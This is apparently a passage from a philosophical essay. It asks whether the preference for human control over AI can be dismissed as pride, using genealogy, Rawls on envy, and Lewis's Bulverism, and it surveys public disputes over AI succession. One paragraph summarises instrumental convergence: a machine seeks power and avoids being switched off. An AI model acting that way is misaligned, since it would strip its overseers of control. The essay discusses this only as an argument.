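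A way of forming beliefs tracks the truth if it tends to lead people to true beliefs rather than false ones. Flipping a coin to decide whether it is raining doesn't track the truth, unlike looking out of the window. Kahane calls influences like the coin "off track", and he includes vanity among them. His example is a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would have admired the opposite just as much. Once she realizes this, she can't treat her admiration as evidence that he has behaved well.

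Her son may have behaved well all the same. Likewise, it would be the genetic fallacy to conclude that human authorship isn't worth having merely because pride makes people want it. Kahane mentions a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if they did, anyone rejecting those views would still have to find a fault in Marx's reasons for them.

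According to Srinivasan's *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (2019), Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel named the genetic fallacy in 1934. Four years later, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished how someone arrived at a theory from whether the theory is any good. He had lost his post in Berlin in 1933, and he seems to have been replying to Nazis who condemned theories, including his own, for their "Jewish origin".

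The ancient Greek poet Xenophanes made an argument much like the pride explanation. He said that if horses could paint, they would paint gods that looked like horses. Srinivasan takes him to be tracing Greek religion to a narcissistic wish for gods in our own image. His argument gives the Greeks a reason to doubt that they knew what the gods looked like, but the gods could still have looked like Greeks.

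### When origins count

An explanation of a belief can also be a good reason for it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of someone who believes that a friend's baby is a boy because they remember that the baby's name is Owen. Similarly, a woman may want self-government because her parents told her about living under a dictator, and what they told her is evidence about dictators.

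A belief's origins undermine it when no good reason helps sustain it. An irrelevant cause somewhere in its history isn't enough, since every belief has one. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, which has no bearing on relativity. Similarly, pride could get a man interested in who should run the world, and reading history might then convince him that rulers whom nobody can remove are dangerous. His belief would have started in pride but would no longer depend on it. Kahane contrasts this with rationalization, in which the original motive also selects the reasons. If the man would have accepted any argument that put humans in charge, his reading has not justified his belief, although someone else could still find good arguments in the same books.

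When we keep asking for reasons, we eventually reach beliefs that rest only on intuition. If someone asks why pain is bad, we can say little except that it seems bad. Kahane thinks debunking is most powerful against these beliefs, because once we distrust the intuition, nothing else supports them. If a person's case for human authorship rests only on a feeling that people ought to decide their own future, and pride produces that feeling, her case is vulnerable to this kind of debunking.

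She can't solve it by pointing out that nearly everyone agrees with her. Kahane quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that the fact that we all have an attitude is no evidence that it is justified if we would all have it either way. A poll in which 90% of people wanted humans in charge would be weak evidence about who should be in charge if pride would have produced the same result anyway.

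Srinivasan argues that debunking a belief is difficult because people can describe the same belief as coming from different sources. A critic might tell her that she is a feminist because of a left-wing education, and she would reply that she formed her views by reflecting on women's experiences. She thinks there is no neutral way to decide between these descriptions, because people who already accept the belief will find the flattering one more accurate. A defender of human authorship can likewise say that his view comes from thinking about what unaccountable rulers have done, not from pride. Evidence could still narrow this dispute, since if his view disappeared whenever somebody soothed his pride, it would be hard to believe that it came from thinking about history.

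### Whether there is anything to track

The debunking argument assumes that status-seeking could lead people away from the truth about what is worth having. Kahane argues that this assumption presupposes objectivism, the view that some things are valuable regardless of anyone's attitudes toward them.

If objectivism is true, status-seeking is plausibly off track, since there is no obvious reason why wanting to outrank others would lead people to the truth about government. But the same worry applies to much else that people value. Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that evolution has had an enormous influence on human values. People who valued their own lives and their children's left more descendants than people who didn't, whether or not those lives were objectively valuable. Darwin thought that if humans had evolved to live like bees, unmarried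 women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Objectivists can say either that natural selection favoured people with true beliefs about value, which is poor science, or that it pushed people's values in directions unrelated to the truth, in which case most of those values are probably mistaken.

So an objectivist who debunks human authorship in this way has to explain why the argument doesn't also debunk the belief that it is good to cure diseases, a common reason for wanting AI to take over. He might answer that vanity misleads people about value and compassion doesn't. But to know this, he would already need a way to tell which values are correct, and he could then use it to assess human authorship directly.

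Street concludes that we should give up objectivism. If values depend on people's attitudes, the nonrational causes of those attitudes don't undermine the values. In one simple version of this view, something is worth having for a person if she would still want it after learning the relevant facts and thinking them over. The debunker then has to show that people would stop wanting human authorship if they learned that their desire for it came from pride.

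Some wishes don't survive the discovery that they came from status-seeking. A man who realizes that he wants a bigger house only because his brother has one may lose interest in it. Another man who took up the cello to impress a girl may remember this and still want to play, because he has come to love playing. People who want human authorship could be like either man. Those who care about being able to change their laws and schools are like the cellist, because they have a reason besides rank to want it.

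However, this view of value also protects people who would still want humans to rank first after thinking it over. The debunker couldn't tell them they were mistaken about what was worth having. He could only point out that some of the harm would fall on other people.

Bernard Williams, who rejected objectivism, thought it was a mistake to be disappointed that our political outlook has an accidental history. In a passage Srinivasan quotes, he says we are "no less contingently formed than the outlook is", so there is no earlier version of us who should have chosen more carefully. Srinivasan agrees that we have to start from the outlook we have, but she doesn't think we have to keep it.

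### What else status-seeking has produced

Status-seeking has helped to produce many things worth keeping, so it can't discredit everything it helps to produce. James Watson's memoir describes the discovery of the structure of DNA as a race against Linus Pauling, and Newton spent years trying to prove that he, not Leibniz, had invented calculus. Renaissance families paid for chapels partly to outdo their neighbours, and many donors like to see their names on hospital wings.

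A debunker can reply that science has an independent check. Watson could become famous only by being right about DNA, because other scientists would test what he said. This is a good reply, but it concedes that status-seeking sometimes leads people to the truth. Whether it leads them to something worthwhile depends on what others admire. A vain dinner guest will give more to a food bank if the other guests applaud the biggest donor, but will drink too much if they applaud the heaviest drinker.

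The important question is what people would have to do to earn the status they want. Unlike pride in being the cleverest species, pride in running our own affairs might give people a reason to govern well, because governing badly is embarrassing.

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah describes campaigns that worked in this way in *The Honor Code* (2010), his book about how duelling among British gentlemen, foot-binding in China and the Atlantic slave trade ended. According to Times Higher Education's *Unshackling a great notion*, most people agreed that these practices were wrong long before anyone organized an effective movement against them, so new arguments weren't needed. Appiah thinks the deciding factor was honor, which is roughly people's concern to deserve and receive respect.

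Foot-binding had lasted for centuries but disappeared within decades around 1900, after Chinese leaders concluded that it shamed them before the world. According to Kirkus Reviews, duelling finally ended when a few men who weren't aristocrats fought duels, because gentlemen could no longer use it to show their rank. In Britain, abolition succeeded only once most people agreed that slavery dishonored the nation. Even some intensely racist workers supported it, because their own dignity depended on labor, which slavery dishonored.

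A concern for status can lead people to a value that other reasons fully support. If the parents of a Chinese girl born in 1910 left her feet unbound so that foreigners would respect China, she could walk just as well as if they had done it for her sake. Ending foot-binding was justified regardless of its effect on China's honor, because the practice crippled girls.

Historians may not accept that honor mattered so much. A critic in The New York Review of Books argues that changes in social class and public opinion strengthened the traditional moral and legal objections to duelling, and that the ridicule that met foot-binding is almost unthinkable in the case of slavery. Even if Appiah is right, *Review of The Honor Code* points out that honor had kept all three practices going for centuries before it helped to end them. His fourth case is the honor killing of women in present-day Pakistan.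 If all we know is that people's honor is involved, we can't tell whether they are defending something good. To justify human authorship, we would need a reason other than honor, just as the injury to girls' feet was a reason to end foot-binding.

### A history that supports the value

A vindicatory genealogy is an account of where a value came from that gives us a reason to keep it. Williams introduced the term, and Srinivasan cites Hobbes's and Locke's stories about the origin of the state as famous examples. In *Purity and Practical Reason*, Smyth (2023) describes the method as imagining a highly simplified society, called a state of nature, and showing how an idea could have developed there. Hume did this for property, Edward Craig for knowledge and Williams for truthfulness.

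Craig starts from people's need for information from one another. Suppose some villagers want to know whether the river is safe to cross. One neighbour has just been there, and another is guessing. The villagers could use a word for people whose answers others can rely on, and Craig thinks the concept of knowledge serves this purpose. As Kusch and McKenna summarize it in *The Genealogy of Relativism and Absolutism*, the concept's function is to "flag good informants". We therefore have a reason to keep the concept even if nobody ever manages to define it.

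Williams added that villagers can pool what they have seen only if they take care to get things right and then say what they believe. But each would sometimes gain by lying, for instance about where the best berries are. If they valued honesty only when it suited them, nobody could rely on anyone, so they get the benefits of honesty only if enough of them value it for its own sake.

In *Précis of The Practical Origins of Ideas*, Queloz describes practices that are useful only because people have motives for them that don't depend on their usefulness. He calls this self-effacing functionality. People can discover that honesty works this way and remain honest. *The Practical Origins of Ideas* (Queloz, 2021) compares its method to that of an archaeologist who works out what a mysterious relic was for by reconstructing the lives of the people who used it.

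We can tell a similar story about human authorship, set in a valley of farming villages that depend on ditches for river water. In some villages a powerful outsider runs the ditches, and in others the villagers run them themselves.

The self-governing villages can dismiss a ditch manager who waters his cousin's field first. They also correct mistakes quickly, because the people who notice a field drying out can change the schedule. And nobody can demand a third of the harvest in return for water.

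Suppose a rich landowner offers to run a village's ditches for free, and would do it better than the villagers do. Villagers who care only about this year's harvest accept. Ten years later, only his men know how to work the gates, and he starts to charge. In the next village, people are proud of never having had a master, so they turn him down. They have worse harvests for ten years but keep their independence. Their pride has the same effect as the love of honesty in Williams's story, because it keeps the practice going through the years when it seems not to be worth the trouble. If human authorship has a history like this, status-seeking may be part of why the value has been useful.

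Queloz thinks that a genealogy should begin with a simple model and then add real history. Some history does fit this one. The Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule, killed two to three million people, and India has had no famine on that scale since independence in 1947. The economist Amartya Sen's explanation was that governments that face elections and a free press can't afford to let people starve. (He also observed that democratic India did much less well against everyday malnutrition, which makes fewer headlines.)

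### Problems with the history

The villagers' reasons for running their own ditches depend on facts about the landowner. He wants some of their grain and knows less than they do about their fields. Queloz recommends changing such details to find out when a practice would lose its point. An AI in the landowner's place might differ from him in every relevant way:

| Benefit of self-rule | Why the villagers need it | When they would no longer need it |
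|---|---|---|
| Accountability | The landowner may favour his friends | The AI is impartial and has no aims that conflict with theirs |
| Correction of errors | The villagers notice mistakes before he does | The AI notices sooner and puts them right |
| Protection from exploitation | He gains by taking their grain | The AI wants nothing that they have |

If an AI met all these conditions, the genealogy would give people no reason to keep running things themselves, because the need that once justified doing so would be gone.

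But they would have to be sure that the conditions held, and would go on holding, before making a decision they couldn't reverse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that handing over to a good AI would make the world better by 10 units and handing over to a bad one would make it worse by 1,000. A handover is then a good bet only if people are more than 99% sure that the AI is good. If both figures were 1,000, because many people would die without the AI's help, they would need to be only a little more than 50% sure. (These figures compare handing over now with never doing so. If people can safely wait and learn more, they should demand more certainty.)

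Self-effacing functionality is also a reason for patience, since the value protects people only if they don't give it up as soon as they get a good offer. But it can't be a reason to keep the value forever, because people could defend any outdated custom in the same way.

A value can also outgrow its original use. Friendship may have begun as a kind of mutual insurance, but people with good insurance still value their friends. *Vindicating reasons* warns against assuming that every reason for a value must be available to people who don't already hold it. Someone who has never helped govern anything, for example, may not see what people get from it besides good decisions. So there may be further reasons to keep human authorship, but its defenders would still have to say what they are.

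The story of the villages may also be a just-so story, since one could just as easily imagine that the villages that obeyed the best engineer had the best harvests, and that their descendants grew up deeply valuing obedience. Srinivasan notes that Cohen and Nagel described another genetic fallacy, which is to assume that whatever is logically simplest must have come first in time. She thinks many vindicatory genealogies face this problem.

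Queloz replies that the state of nature is openly fictional and doesn't describe our ancestors. In *Defending Genealogy as Conceptual Reverse-Engineering*, a response to three critics, he rejects the assumption that a genealogy must be either an idealized model or history. So he isn't passing off fiction as fact, but we still need evidence to choose between the valley where people loved independence and the one where they loved obedience.

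A value's present benefits can justify keeping it, even if we don't know why our ancestors adopted it. If elections help to prevent famines, we should keep elections, even if the Athenians started voting out of vanity. An account of a value's origins can still draw attention to benefits that people take for granted and to the conditions those benefits depend on.

Srinivasan asks why a good pedigree should count in favour of an idea at all. She thinks the more important use of a genealogy is to show what an idea does in practice and whose power it protects. One of her examples is the work of the historian Samuel Moyn, who argues that the language of human rights has helped to legitimise Western intervention, and has left room for inequality to grow because it requires only that everyone have enough.

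The idea of human authorship could also protect the wrong people. A dictator who doesn't want an AI to audit his police can say that humans, not machines, must govern. Even in the imaginary valley, "the villagers decide" might mean that the men with land decide, so the ditch manager answers to them and not to their wives or labourers. The benefits in the story come from letting the people who depend on the ditches hold the manager to account, so they are no reason to support a government merely because its members are human.

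### Rawls's answer to Freud

Freud also traced the demand for justice to envy and jealousy. As Rawls (1999) summarizes his account in *A Theory of Justice*, some people jealously guard their advantages, and others envy them and try to take those advantages away. Eventually both groups realize that the fighting hurts them, so they settle for equal treatment and come to think of it as justice. Freud thought this happens among children in the nursery. Conservative writers have likewise attributed modern demands for equality to envy.

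Rawls answers by defining envy more carefully. Envious people are hostile to those who are better off, even when they lose nothing by it themselves, and would give up something of their own to narrow the gap. Resentful people believe that others are better off because of an injustice, and must be ready to say what the injustice is. A girl who complains that her brother gets all their parents' attention may be envious, but she may also have a justified resentment of unfair treatment.

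Rawls distinguishes envy from grudgingness, the wish of people who are already ahead to keep others behind. Grudgingness fits pride in human rank better than envy does, at least until machines have clearly overtaken people. Someone who would cripple a safe and useful AI just to keep humans ahead would be grudging in Rawls's sense.

Rawls tests whether a principle depends on envy by asking whether people without envy would choose it. He imagines them choosing principles for their society without knowing their own place in it, and argues that they would choose equal basic liberties. Since he can justify every feature of this imaginary choice without mentioning envy, the principle doesn't depend on envy, even if some of its supporters are envious. A principle requiring equal shares of everything may fail the test, since Rawls suggests that only envious people might insist on it.

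Human authorship passes a similar test if we can derive it from premises that make no use of pride:

1. People have different aims, and they sometimes change them.
2. Whoever decides the main course of civilization affects which aims people can pursue, and may make mistakes.
3. People should therefore be able to challenge these decisions and change course.
4. They could not do this if AI systems, and not people, had the final say.
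5. Therefore, people should keep the final say.

This argument doesn't depend on humanity's rank or on how anyone feels about it. It would apply equally to rule by a stupid machine or by a committee of ordinary people whom nobody could remove, and it would hold even if people were delighted to have been overtaken. The risk of mistakes is a reason to let people change course, and so is Rawls's view that free people give priority to being able to revise their aims. Human authorship in this form can therefore be justified without appealing to status.

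The value that passes the test is narrower than some people want. Under it, citizens could let an AI run the tax system for five years, provided that they could take the job back. A rule that no machine may ever hold such a job, or ever be cleverer than people, would need a further premise. The danger from such machines might provide one, but if the rule can be justified only by assuming that humans must come first, it fails the test.

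People without pride might also make exceptions. Rawls allows a society to restrict basic liberties when this is necessary to reach conditions in which everyone can enjoy them. If nothing but an AI could bring a civilization through a catastrophe, these people might put it in charge for a time.

A principle can pass the test even if some people who appeal to it are insincere. Rawls accepts that talk of justice often masks envy. He suggests judging a person's sincerity by whether she applies her principle to cases that don't affect her or, better still, to cases in which she would lose by it. A politician who says that people must decide their own future should therefore be willing to let a province vote on leaving her country.

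Rawls doesn't think that caring about status is always a vice. He considers self-respect perhaps the most important good that people need whatever their plans, and he thinks that unequal liberties damage it by publicly marking some citizens as inferior. An AI that ruled everyone alike would not mark anyone as inferior to her neighbours, so this argument doesn't apply directly. But Rawls also calls envy excusable when people's circumstances wound their self-respect so badly that nobody could reasonably expect them to feel otherwise. If being ruled by a machine hurt people that badly, the hurt would itself be a harm to weigh against the benefits of AI authorship.

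The derivation is weakest for an AI that never made mistakes and adjusted its plans as soon as people's aims changed. The risk of error would give people no reason to keep the final say. The defender would have to rely on the conviction that people should shape their own aims and the rules they live by, even when something else would do it flawlessly. Many people find this conviction obvious, but it is hard to support with further reasons, so a debunker who could show that pride produces it would have a serious argument.

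## Dismissing opponents' concerns about AI as wounded pride

Accusing people of pride and moving on is much quicker than showing with evidence that pride produced their belief. Such an accusation is a psychologizing dismissal, which answers a view by naming a motive for holding it instead of addressing the case for it. People who argue about AI in public often accuse each other of bad motives, but fewer of these accusations are about wounded pride than one might expect, and the accusers often give arguments too.

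### What people have actually said

The best-known story is one Elon Musk told in April 2026 at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, he testified that he had asked Google co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Page said that would be fine as long as AI survived. Musk called this insane, and Page called him a "speciesist". Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) explains that Page meant Musk cared more about the human species than about a potentially sentient AI. Musk's complaint was that Page didn't put humans first, as the title of Roytburg's (2026) *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* indicates.

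Page's charge was prejudice, which is different from hurt pride, since people can be loyal to humans without thinking them superior.

In Musk's testimony, Page gives no reason for his view. But the physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the two men argue at a party, describes a longer discussion in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). Page argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that things would almost certainly turn out well if people let digital minds be free. Musk kept asking how he could be so confident. So Page did have an argument, though most people who know the story have heard only the insult. (If speciesism was behind Musk's objection, he may be recovering. Teslo quotes him describing the spread of superintelligence to the stars as a great success for a "biological bootloader", meaning humanity.)

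Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award, urged people in a 2023 talk to prepare for humanity's succession by AI and not to fear it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons to expect it:

1. Nobody can decide for humanity as a whole.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
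4. The most intelligent agents tend to gain resources and power.

None of these steps mentions anyone's motives. Sutton said that people could choose to be proud of AIs as their offspring or horrified that AIs aren't human. He recommended pride, but he didn't attribute the horror to pride. His four steps are about what will happen, so even if they are right, people could reasonably be horrified.

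The economist Robin Hanson comes closer to dismissing such concerns. He has traced much of the fear of AI to an evolved suspicion of outsiders, which makes people see AIs as a rival tribe rather than as descendants. He also argues that our biological descendants will probably differ greatly from us and take over the world from us, so anyone who accepts that prospect needs a reason to object when the descendants are artificial. One possible reason is that people have long experience of raising children who don't kill their parents, and no comparable experience with AI.

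The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2015 that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. A commenter in the online discussion *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* quotes a later version, in which Pinker objects to imagining that an intelligent tool will develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". He argues that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals and doesn't come with any particular goal. In his view, humans want to dominate because they evolved by competing with each other, and engineers needn't build that desire into a machine.

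The commenters reply that Pinker has missed the argument he is attacking. They cite instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek some of the same means. A machine whose only goal was to prove theorems could prove more of them with more computers, and none if somebody switched it off. It might therefore seek power without any lust for it. If this is right, the case for worrying about AI doesn't depend on the machine being like us, so it doesn't matter whether the people who worry are projecting their own psychology.

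In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander accused Pinker of saying, or helping others to say, that people fear AI only because they are male, and that their unconventional lifestyles make them untrustworthy. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) denied calling him names and wrote that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. He added that Alexander was taking the criticism personally and writing as if defending his honour. This is the closest their exchange comes to a charge of wounded pride, and it concerns Alexander's pride in himself, not in the human species. Alexander more or less admitted it in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026), where he wrote that he had proposed a debate because California law didn't let him propose a duel.

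### The dispute of November 2026

Neither Mills nor Castro quotes anyone who accuses an opponent of wounded pride, though the argument over giving decisions to superintelligent AI would be a natural place to find that accusation.

In Mills (2026), *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Dario Amodei accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He said they repeat slogans about human control without building their products any differently. That is a reason to doubt their sincerity, but it has no bearing on whether humans should stay in control. Amodei himself said that people should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security, so he agreed with his rivals' stated position while questioning their motives.

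According to The Harvard Crimson, Dean Ball told a Harvard audience that the opposite view, his industry's consensus about AI taking over, rests on a shared intuition that this is inevitable rather than on agreement that it is good. The resignation he described may well be common, but people who are resigned to something can still be right that it is coming.

The explicit charge that people resist because coming second hurts is easier to find in essays about humanity in general than in writing about named people, probably because a named person might reply.

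### Pride on every side

Freud attributed people's rejection of his theory to wounded pride, and Turing gave a similar explanation for doubts that machines could think. Others have since applied it to people who fear AI, including those who expect it to become a rival. The science writer Philip Ball attributes the fear to a different kind of pride in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026). He thinks that technology companies have cultivated a myth of super-smart men, now believe it themselves, and imply that AI is dangerous because it is the product of their special genius.

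The psychiatrist and philosopher Thomas Fuchs blames pride for the building of AI and for the wish to hand over to it. In *Narcissistic Depressive Technoscience*, a 2024 essay in The New Atlantis, he argues that people once felt valuable because God had made them in his image. Without God, they feel empty and look for a flattering reflection of themselves in intelligent machines. They are proud to have created a new species, but then they compare themselves with it, become ashamed of their bodies, and start to think that humanity should make way. Fuchs calls this collective narcissism. (He means a grand self-image that covers up a feeling of worthlessness, which isn't quite what the psychologists' questionnaires measure.)

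Fuchs wants humans to keep responsibility for the earth because he thinks only they are capable of freedom. He denies that AI is superior to people, and points out that AlphaGo doesn't know what a game is. Others attribute such views to wounded pride, while Fuchs attributes the rival view to narcissism. He and a critic could accuse each other of these motives without learning anything about AI.

Pride can lead people to opposite views of AI, so we can't predict someone's view from their pride unless we know what they are proud of. An engineer who is proud of his inventions may welcome a machine that outthinks him, while a translator who is proud of her ear for language may hate it. A researcher could ask people what they are proud of, predict their views on AI authorship from the answers, and then check the predictions. A researcher who learned their views first could almost always find a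 form of pride to match.

If pride works in both directions, it may also decide many people's views without changing how many oppose AI authorship. Suppose that 60 people in 100 oppose it. Ten of them would accept it if not for pride, and ten of the other 40 would oppose it if not for pride. Pride decided the views of 20 people, yet without it there would still be 60 opponents. Mentioning only the ten proud opponents leaves out the ten people whom pride led to accept AI authorship.

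### Lewis's rule

In an essay from the 1940s, C. S. Lewis named this kind of dismissal "Bulverism" after an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver. At age five, Ezekiel hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man." The boy concludes that he needn't refute his opponents and can just assume they are wrong and explain how they came to be so silly.

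Lewis's rule is that we must show *that* a man is wrong before we start explaining *why*. He gives the example of someone who claims to have a lot of money in the bank. If we suspect him of wishful thinking, we should check his sums. His wishes matter only if the sums are wrong, and then only as a possible explanation for an error we have already found.

Lewis had a further argument against followers of Freud and Marx, who traced beliefs to hidden desires or class interests. He asked whether such influences taint *all* thoughts or only some. If they taint all thoughts, they taint Freud's and Marx's too. If they taint only some, we have to examine the reasons for each thought to find out which. Similarly, if pride distorts everything people think about AI, it also distorts the pride explanation.

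Alexander followed the rule in his letter to Pinker, promising to answer Pinker's arguments first and impugn his honour afterwards. In 2022 Pinker had doubted that larger language models would stop making elementary mistakes, such as failing to add one trophy to two, and in 2023 he had doubted that progress would be rapid. Alexander pointed out that GPT-4 could add the trophies and that its successors had done much harder things. He called Pinker stubborn only after that, so a reader can accept the point about the trophies and ignore the remark about Pinker's character. Pinker's reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), also starts with something readers can check, a quotation from a forecast Alexander co-wrote in which an AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

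### When motives matter

Lewis's rule is too strict when we have to take somebody's word for something. If a salesman says that a used car has never been in an accident, we can take into account that he wants to sell it without first proving him wrong.

Suppose a retired judge says that judges notice things about witnesses that no AI could. We can't check this ourselves, and we start out thinking it is 50% likely to be true. She would say it with probability 0.9 if it were true, and with probability 0.3 if it were false, since even careful people make mistakes. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that it is true, given that she said it, is:

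(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

Her statement raised our confidence from 50% to 75% because we assumed she had a 90% chance of making it if it were true and a 30% chance if it were false. Then we learn that she is so proud of her profession that she had a 90% chance of making it either way, so our confidence returns to 50%.

| What we know about the judge | Chance she says it if true | Chance she says it if false | Our confidence after hearing it |
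|---|---|---|---|
| She is careful and impartial | 0.9 | 0.3 | 75% |
| Pride influences her somewhat | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Pride would make her say it regardless | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |
| Pride makes her reluctant to say it | 0.6 | 0.05 | 92% |

Her pride makes her statement worthless as evidence, but it isn't evidence that she is mistaken. Our confidence doesn't fall below 50% when we find out about her pride, because that would require her to be more likely to make the statement when it was false than when it was true.

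If we only suspect her of pride, we should discount her claim less. If there is a 30% chance that she would make it whether or not it is true, and a 70% chance that she is careful, the chance that she makes it when it is false is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.48. Our confidence in the claim then falls only from 75% to about 65%.

The bottom row of the table describes someone who says something that hurts her own pride. If the judge had said that an AI was better than she was at spotting liars, her claim would have been more convincing than the same claim from an AI company.

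Now suppose the judge argues that a bill before parliament would let an AI decide cases and leave defendants with no right of appeal. Anyone can check this by reading the bill. If she has described it correctly, her pride doesn't weaken her argument. Her pride is still a reason to look for what she left out, such as how often human judges convict innocent people, but that has to be judged on its merits too.

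Philip Ball's complaint is mostly about testimony. He objects that the public takes warnings of extinction seriously because they come from the people who make the technology, who are assumed to know best. If vanity would lead these people to give the warnings whether or not they were true, we should stop relying on their word.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), Alexander suggests checking such charges by seeing whether people without the motive say the same thing. He was answering the charge that companies exaggerate the danger of AI to make money. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. He adds that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies.

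This answers the charge about money well, but it answers Ball's charge about vanity less well, because academics can also enjoy believing that their field is important enough to end the world. Pride in the species is even harder to rule out because everyone who testifies is human, although some people care much less about humanity's rank than others.

The case for human authorship depends less on testimony than these warnings do. Someone who says that people should be able to remove whoever governs them isn't reporting something only she has seen, so we would lose very little evidence if we found out that she was proud.

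### Questions to ask

Suppose a hospital manager says that his nurses oppose an AI that assigns beds because they are too proud to take orders from a machine. Someone deciding whether to believe him could ask:

- **What did the nurses say, and has he answered it?** If they said that the AI puts confused patients too far from the nurses' station, somebody can go and look.
- **Are we relying on their word?** If they say that the old system felt safer, their pride matters. If they have counted the falls on the ward, it matters much less.
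- **How does he know that they are proud?** Their opposition isn't enough, because they would also oppose a bad system.
- **Would he have blamed pride if they had taken the other side?** If they had welcomed the AI, he might have said they were proud of working in such a modern hospital.
- **Do people without the motive agree with them?** The patients' families don't lose any rank to the AI, so it would be useful to know what they think.
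- **Does he have a similar motive himself?** He may be proud of having bought the system, though it could still be a good one.
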